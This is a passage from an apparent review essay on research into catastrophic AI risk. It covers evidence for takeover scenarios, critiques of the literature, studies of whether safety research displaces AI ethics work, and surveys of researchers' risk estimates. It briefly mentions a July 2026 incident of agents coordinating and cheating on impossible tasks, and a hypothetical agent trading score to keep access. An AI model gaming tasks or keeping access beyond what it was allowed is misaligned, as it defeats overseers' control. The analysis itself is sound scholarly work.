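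Even the factor of four is right only if the later links remain as likely as they were. The July incident showed that hundreds of agents could work together, which could make a future takeover more likely to succeed. It also gave companies a reason to watch for such coordination, which could make success less likely. If the warning were effective enough, confirming an early link could even lower the overall risk.

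An observation also has to favour one explanation over another. Suppose someone who regards AI models as crude score-chasers gave a 90% chance of seeing them cheat on impossible tasks, while someone who expects a takeover gave 95%. Seeing the cheating would multiply the odds in favour of the second view by 95/90, or about 1.06. Seeing an agent accept a lower score to keep its access after the task ended would be more informative. If the first person gave that a 1% chance and the second 20%, seeing it would multiply the odds by 20.

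Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But he also says that there is no quantitative model for estimating this chance and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to take a frequency. He calls any figure a subjective opinion. An author who reports the July incident could therefore claim strong support for the first link without attaching a probability to extinction.

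### What the Karlsruhe review found

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, examined how well peer-reviewed papers support their claims about existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, the researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", and for papers on uncontrollable or rogue AI.

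The search produced 233 results. After removing 45 duplicates, the three researchers read the abstracts of the remaining 188 papers and kept 110 for closer study. They then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

The review found bold claims with little support. Many papers measured AI mainly by comparison with people, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Authors often assumed that a machine would acquire these properties as its performance improved, without showing how. Definitions of AGI were poor throughout.

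Calculated probabilities and dates were also common. Bareis and colleagues cite Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini as speculating that progress in language-model agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. The reviewers think such figures make a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. Almost no paper discussed the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that a runaway AI would need. One exception was Thorstad, who pointed to physical and economic limits on the growth of machine intelligence.

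The last complaint is a serious problem for the fifth link. A paper that claims a system could defeat humanity should explain where the system would run and who would supply its power. The complaint about consciousness matters less to Ngo and colleagues' argument, because their term "situational awareness" does not imply consciousness.

The review has weaknesses too. It mostly reports its findings with words like "many" and "a considerable proportion", so readers can't tell whether a fault appeared in 20 papers or 60. Its search terms would also miss an experiment on reward hacking that never mentioned catastrophe, and researchers often leave catastrophe out when they write up work on the early steps towards it. Bareis and colleagues say nobody can prove or disprove these futures. That is true of the complete scenario, but researchers can test some of the steps towards it.

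Bareis and colleagues had expected the databases' strict standards to ensure good arguments, and they were disappointed. They ask whether journals that compete for citations might favour sensational claims. Their results show that peer review lets weak papers on this subject through, but not how many worse ones it stopped, because they did not compare the published papers with rejected or unreviewed ones.

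They also observe that critics seem to publish outside these databases. This fits the complaint in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical case. Referees who mostly read one side's papers may not know which objections to raise.

### Nuclear winter and asteroids

Other fields publish on disasters no one has witnessed. In 1983 Turco, Toon and colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool much of the planet. Scientists still disagree about how much soot the fires would produce, but they can divide the problem into parts they know how to measure: how much smoke there is, how high it rises, how long it stays there, and what the cold would do to crops.

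Researchers can also compare some models of catastrophic risk with real events. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put enough material into the upper atmosphere to cool the world by about half a degree, which let climate scientists check their models. In the same year, some of the researchers behind the nuclear winter theory warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt the weather across much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do this, and the effects were mainly regional. The prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, and its failure taught researchers something about when smoke rises.

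Asteroid researchers are even better able to test their claims. An impact about 66 million years ago left a crater in Mexico and wiped out most of the dinosaurs. Craters and telescope surveys give a rough frequency for impacts of different sizes, and astronomers can calculate the path of a particular asteroid. In February 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 reached about 3%. Within days, new observations reduced it to almost zero. NASA tested a defence in 2022 by flying a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid, which cut the time it took to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

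Research on AI catastrophe has no record of past cases and no accepted theory for predicting the behavior of much more capable systems from experiments on present ones. Physicists can apply the same laws to a small asteroid and a large one, but nobody knows whether the cheating seen in July will grow, shrink or change in kind as models improve.

AI researchers have an advantage over those who study nuclear winter, because they can experiment on the technology itself instead of relying on evidence from volcanic eruptions. But AI systems are harder to measure than a hazard such as an asteroid in one respect, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

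Researchers writing about catastrophic risk could still make predictions as definite as the one about Kuwait. For example, they could predict how often the next generation of models will cheat on impossible tasks after being told that people will read their reasoning, and say what rate would make them think the danger is smaller than they had claimed.

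## Whether such work displaces other research

If catastrophic-risk research were displacing work on present harms, AI ethics researchers would publish fewer papers, have a lower acceptance rate, raise less money or receive less public attention than they would without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the available studies provide indirect evidence at best.

A field's falling share of conference papers is weak evidence that safety research has displaced work in that field. Suppose a conference accepts 50 ethics papers out of 1,000 one year and 80 out of 2,000 a few years later. The share has dropped from 5% to 4%, but there are 30 more ethics papers. To know whether safety research displaced any, we would need to know how many ethics papers researchers would have published without it. If they would have published 100, safety research displaced 20, even though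 the number of ethics papers rose.

### Accepted papers since 2020

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the most detailed count, covering 69,290 main-track papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences are large machine learning and language-processing venues, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and ACL. The other three, FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, specialise in ethics and society.

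A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases. A second model then re-examined the 8,374 papers in those two classes, and Silva and Oduro dropped the ones where the concern was a side note. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
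|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 times |

Most of the growth in safety papers is recent. Their number rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and in 2025 they overtook ethics papers. The gap that year was wider at the seven mainstream conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

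But ethics research did not shrink, and it made up between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. There were about 1,215 ethics papers in 2025, almost 300 more than the roughly 920 there would have been at the 2020 share. That is about 75 fewer than the roughly 1,290 there would have been at the 2021–24 average of 6.4%, but a gap that small could be due to chance or to a change in which conferences grew fastest.

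Only the share of papers on other topics fell, by about seven percentage points. If safety papers displaced any research, it was more likely work on topics such as faster training than work on discrimination.

Safety research didn't drive ethics researchers into their own conferences. The share of ethics papers published at the three specialist conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, although this is partly because the mainstream conferences were growing faster.

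Ethics research might still have grown more without the boom in safety research, especially since chatbots gave researchers many new harms to study. If safety displaces ethics, ethics should have grown most slowly at the conferences where safety grew fastest. Silva and Oduro have figures for each conference but do not report this comparison. They also counted only accepted papers, so their data can't show whether ethics submissions became harder to publish. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so researchers could at least calculate acceptance rates by subject there.

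### How many of the papers are about catastrophe

Silva and Oduro's safety class is much wider than catastrophic-risk research:

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Resistance to altered inputs | 127 |
| Safeguards | 124 |
| Supervising systems that are hard to check | 113 |
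| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 |
| Theory of idealised agents | 37 |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 28 |
| Other | 81 |

Under their rules, interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies a toy model. A paper on how a tiny network learns to add numbers would count, even if the work was not motivated by extinction risk. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers describe no harm of any kind.

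Silva and Oduro measured research on catastrophic risk by counting papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, and were surprised to find only 28. If each of those papers had replaced an ethics paper, ethics would have lost less than 1% of its output over six years.

The figure of 28 is too low, however, because it leaves out theory about agents that resist shutdown and six papers on strategy and forecasting, and because authors who worry about catastrophe often don't mention it in their abstracts. The number of catastrophic-risk papers is between 28 and 2,182, probably much nearer the lower end. The theory of idealised agents, the sort of work that produced the power-seeking theorem, hardly grew, from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025.

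A critic could answer that interpretability and red-teaming grew because people who feared catastrophe funded them and encouraged students to work on them. If so, the displacement would come from the wider field, and the abstracts would not mention the fear of catastrophe behind it. That is possible, but companies selling chatbots also have commercial reasons to want models that resist attack and follow instructions.

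The labels are uncertain. A second language model matched the study's labels for 98% of papers on whether they belonged in the two main classes. It matched for only 85% on whether the concern was central, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the study's label in 73% of cases.

The method also puts each paper in exactly one class. Suppose a paper finds that training a chatbot to avoid dangerous answers makes it refuse harmless questions from people who write in a particular dialect. This result concerns both safety and ethics, but the paper would count toward only one. This makes the two subjects appear to compete more than they do.

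### Race and the scope of safety

Silva and Oduro focus more on whose harm counts as a safety problem than on how many papers each field publishes. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all humanity. Colonialism and slavery relied on excluding Black and Indigenous people from this idea of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety has inherited the same idea, so it treats a danger that would reach the people included as a catastrophe, but treats harm to Black communities as bias and leaves it to another field.

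Silva and Oduro argue that the safety frameworks AI companies publish influence which tests researchers build, and that these tests influence which research gets funded and published. The frameworks typically set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, at which a company must take precautions. Most have no such threshold for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. Such influence would displace other research without competition for places at a conference.

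Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only three of which described racial harm in the language of safety. Researchers presented several of the 254 as ethics research even though the papers showed that safety measures had themselves done harm, for instance when filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English.

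Some of this follows from the definitions, which normally put work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three checks that they say do not depend on the classes. One check counts how often safety papers mention race, and it does depend on the classes, because the model had already put most papers on racist output outside the safety class. The wording of the 254 papers is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately from the class.

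Safety researchers seldom write about race, but the results don't establish that Wynter's theory explains why. Most safety papers study the inside of a model or ways to attack it, and most don't mention harm to people of any race. Race-focused ethics papers increased as safety research grew, from 17 in 2020 (0.24% of all accepted papers) to 69 in 2025 (0.34%). That is still very few, and a conference could help by treating a paper on how safety filters fail Black users as safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of the field would allow.

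### Who works with whom

Safety research could also displace ethics research by drawing researchers away from it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both.

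They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% were between members of the same camp. If two camps of equal size had collaborated at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile, because the 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still about 53%, so most of this concentration arises because some people have many co-authors, whatever their subject. The fields are also less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, because just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both sides in their work.

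If the two fields employ different people, safety can grow without taking anyone away from ethics. The fields may still compete for the same new doctoral students, and a map of co-authors can't show what a student would have studied instead. Following individuals would be more useful, for example by counting how many people who wrote only about ethics in 2021 wrote only about safety in 2025.

Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do, and include work such as the robustness of ordinary image classifiers. Silva and Oduro compared the labels on 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies and found that their own labels matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. Over the whole period, Roytburg and Miller count almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro count nearly twice as many ethics papers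 as safety papers. Whether and when safety overtook ethics therefore depends heavily on how one defines safety.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how the two fields write about each other. Their sample contained 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, some of which were preprints from company laboratories and research groups. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. The model had the full text of all but 19 papers.

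The study found that 95.4% of the papers did little to combine the two fields' concerns or to discuss the other field's views. Another 72 papers combined the concerns without discussing the other field's views in any depth, and 59 did both. Only 32 papers discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach, and 26 of those came from the ethics side.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a refusal to discuss the conflict. "Refusal" seems too strong for many of the papers. Someone who studies bias in credit scoring has no particular reason to bring up loss of control. The simpler reading is that most researchers work on their own subject and leave the argument about priorities for other venues.

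The numbers for the smaller groups are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's on one score and less well on the other. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

The 59 papers that engaged with both fields show that one piece of research can serve both. Eighteen dealt with moral reasoning and 15 with how an AI system learns what people want. Safety researchers ask how to teach a system human values, and ethics researchers ask whose values those are. A paper that answers both questions doesn't take a place from either field.

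### Public attention

The displacement argument is often about what the public and politicians notice, and there is experimental evidence on this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. All participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

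In experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the third and largest experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, there was a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

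These experiments are good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. But a person can rate both dangers eight out of ten and then read, donate or vote with only one of them in mind. The participants also answered straight after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't measure the effect of years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the appropriately modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

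Public alarm about extinction rose in the spring of 2023, and what followed gives some idea of the effect outside a survey. Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were more common afterwards than in the months before, though searches for autonomous weapons were less common. Three well-known critics of the focus on extinction, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the same time.

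General interest in AI was growing at the time, so some of this would have happened anyway. After adjustment for that interest, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Attention to catastrophic risk is more likely to displace other subjects when an agenda has a fixed length. An executive order can be extended to cover more subjects, and President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later lasted only two days. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

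### Money

Public funding figures are few, but they don't show a collapse in support for work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, after the alarm about existential risk had begun, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Its previous grant, in 2021, was about $115,000 a year. Over the same period, Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how many years.

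These grants make an immediate and severe loss of money unlikely. A smaller or slower loss is still possible, since foundations take months to decide on a grant and might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Ford was also already committed to this kind of work, so a funder with no settled view about AI would be a better test.

There is even less evidence about the funding of conference papers, most of which come from universities and companies. Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of safety research partly to "monetary influence" but measured only papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields, but they did not study it. Public funders could answer part of the question by publishing their approval rates for ethics and safety proposals before and after 2023, although a fall in the ethics rate could simply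 mean that more people had applied.

### Places at a conference

A main track that accepts papers based on their quality has no fixed number of places to divide among subjects. If reviewers find another 50 sound papers on loss of control, the conference can accept them without rejecting 50 on fairness. NeurIPS came close to working this way in 2025, when it accepted fewer papers than its venue could hold.

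An area chair's account suggests that papers still compete to some extent. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, leimao describes recommending four papers. The conference accepted two and rejected the others, which had average scores of 4.25 and 4. leimao had also been notified that one of the four scored below the average of all the papers recommended that year, and had to give the senior area chairs stronger reasons for accepting it. If chairs judge papers against the average, many excellent papers on any subject make it slightly harder for other papers to be accepted.

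Even under a strict quota, the loss to ethics would be small. If NeurIPS had exactly 5,290 places and gave 100 of them to additional catastrophic-risk papers, those would displace 100 papers from across the field. Ethics made up 4.2% of papers at the mainstream conferences in 2025, so it would lose about four. The loss would be much larger only if the chairs treated safety and ethics as competing for a single allocation, which the main track's rules do not include.

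Reviewers' time is also limited, and even rejected papers use it. But conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit, so a growing subject brings in some of the reviewers it needs. The shortage would be worst for papers that need unusual expertise. For example, a paper on gradual disempowerment and an ethics paper about labour law might need the same reviewer.

Other parts of the programme are much smaller. The NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025 lists 87 papers chosen for talks and six invited speakers. If one of the six had spoken about extinction, that subject would have had a sixth of the most prominent places at the conference, and another speaker would have lost a place. That speaker might have worked on robotics or neuroscience, so the lost talk would not necessarily have been about ethics.

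The NeurIPS position track was also small in its first year, with 40 places. Ten papers on catastrophic risk would have left 30 places for all other topics, including copyright, privacy and the environment. An author writing about present harms could reasonably have complained of being crowded out. But NeurIPS chose to keep the number low, and organisers can avoid that complaint by accepting more papers.

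## What AI researchers think of the risk and of research on it

Many conference authors also review, so what they think of catastrophic risk can affect which papers get in. Surveys are a better guide to the opinions of thousands of authors than journalists' impressions of the mood at NeurIPS 2025. Researchers have run several surveys since 2016. They usually asked how likely a catastrophe is and, more relevant to the conferences, whether safety research deserves more priority.

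### Surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, ran the first one with colleagues in 2016. They asked NeurIPS and ICML authors to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

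In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 (17%) replied. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the survey, and a second paper on it, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gives the respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome as 2%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both rounds. In 2022, 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors replied (a 17% response rate). The median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and 48% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. In 2023 AI Impacts added authors from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and a machine learning journal, and received 2,778 replies (15%). The median stayed the same, but the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%.

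AI Impacts also asked more directly about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version of this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared their answers with those of AI models and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

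A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers is harder to compare. Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could have given either answer, because people differ on how likely something must be to count as plausible.

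AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The responses predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

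Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a newer, much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but the largest group, 38%, saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, so they may not have published at a conference. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

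### Priority for safety research

AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues all asked whether safety research should have more priority than it had at the time:

| Survey | Replies | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (17%) | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% |
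| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues changed their definition of safety research in 2019, which may explain part of the jump that year. But AI Impacts kept close to its 2016 wording and also got 68% in 2022, so opinion probably did change. The small rises since then could be due to chance.

These majorities supported safety research in general, which does not show that they support papers on catastrophic risk. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, so a project on biased hiring software would count. In 2023 half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias, which made no difference to the results. A researcher who considers talk of extinction absurd could therefore still ask for much more safety research. The question was also about what society should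 do, and respondents did not have to say which other subject should get less. Fewer might have agreed if the money had to come from their own field.

AI Impacts asked a question closer to the dispute, about Russell's warning that advanced AI will pursue badly specified objectives. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Their position resembles that of Richards, who was glad that some people study extinction but did not want the subject to take priority. A conference that took this position would publish good papers on loss of control but would not try to attract more.

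The same researchers worry more about other harms. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the December 2024 survey thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they answered in their own words. This is consistent with the other results, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as their primary concern.

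In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to a large extent, or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Reviewers who share this opinion may be impatient with a vague paper on catastrophe, but they have less reason to object to one that describes current training methods accurately.

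### Who replies

A response rate of 10–17% is common for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

Suppose 15% of authors reply and 70% of them want more safety research. Support among all authors would be below half only if fewer than about 46% of those who did not reply agreed. A gap of more than 23 points between the two groups would be large but possible.

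Selection can produce much larger differences when people attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same extinction question as AI Impacts' respondents. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, although the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

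In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains how she tried to avoid this problem. Her group wrote individually to every author it could reach, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 about 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the same as among everyone else.

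That is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the median by responding in disproportionate numbers, but weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part after reading the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined why they did so, and 12 answered. Two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but some researchers who think attention to long-term risks displaces other problems may be missing from the surveys for that reason.

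Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. This omission matters more for describing all AI researchers than for judging opinion at NeurIPS or ICML, whose authors AI Impacts did invite. Mitchell also ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for more work, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in 2019, when their respondents had less-cited publication records than nonrespondents and more of them worked at universities. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, however, seniority had little effect on estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

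### What the questions ask

Researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave an average of 9% to the "extremely bad" outcome. When it asked them directly about human extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2%. If anything, the first question should have produced the higher average, because it assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and because "extremely bad" can include disasters that humanity survives.

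Medians can also exaggerate a change, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question chose 10% or more, and the median was 5%. In the 2024 survey, 51% chose 10% or more across the three versions of the question, and the median for the general version was 10%. The median could have doubled even if only a few per cent of researchers had changed their minds.

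People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her reply is plausible, but AI Impacts could test it by showing the same examples to half of its respondents.

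Dietterich complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and he thought such speculation distracted from more urgent problems.

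Grace answered that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also pointed out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Van Erven is right that the general version of the extinction question named no cause, but another version asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer to that version was 10%.

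AI Impacts concedes that "disempowerment" covers many outcomes in which people survive, and some respondents wrote that they had such outcomes in mind. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the survey measured.

The word "catastrophe" can be used even more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 international AI experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and humanity could recover from that.

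Other critics worry that money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism influenced AI Impacts' questions. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that her group spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. A funder could still influence which subjects a survey covers. AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can check both.

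### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the reasons for these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and had 111 respondents. He estimates the response rate at 10%. He also recruited doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded him. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

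In this small sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some respondents must have held both opinions. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to act as an agent with drives of its own. The first group tended to know less about the ideas of AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's claim about self-protection and resources. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15%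 agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But worry about AI could equally lead people to read about safety research. A third factor could also produce both, such as joining a safety fellowship, where people learn the vocabulary and meet worried colleagues at the same time. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from one such fellowship. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

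To test cause and effect, Field randomly gave respondents one of four short passages, including a warning by Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and compared their opinions before and after reading. Their opinions hardly changed, and he found no statistically significant effect. The reading took only a few minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, so this doesn't rule out that longer study changes minds. He also did not measure how well worried respondents knew the sceptics' arguments. They might be just as unfamiliar with Thorstad's work on the limits of machine growth.

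His results help explain why reviews vary. Among academics, 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, so an author who relies on the idea should explain it from the beginning.

### Staff at AI companies

The surveys of conference authors probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at conferences than they used to. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is evidence of concern among company staff. But people sign a letter because they agree with it, and the signatures don't show how many colleagues declined. Company staff also may not publish at conferences or review for them, so the signatories are not a sample of conference authors.

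Interviews with company staff have the same limitation. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as a way to supervise AI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show that some people who know the technology well are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

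### The question the surveys left out

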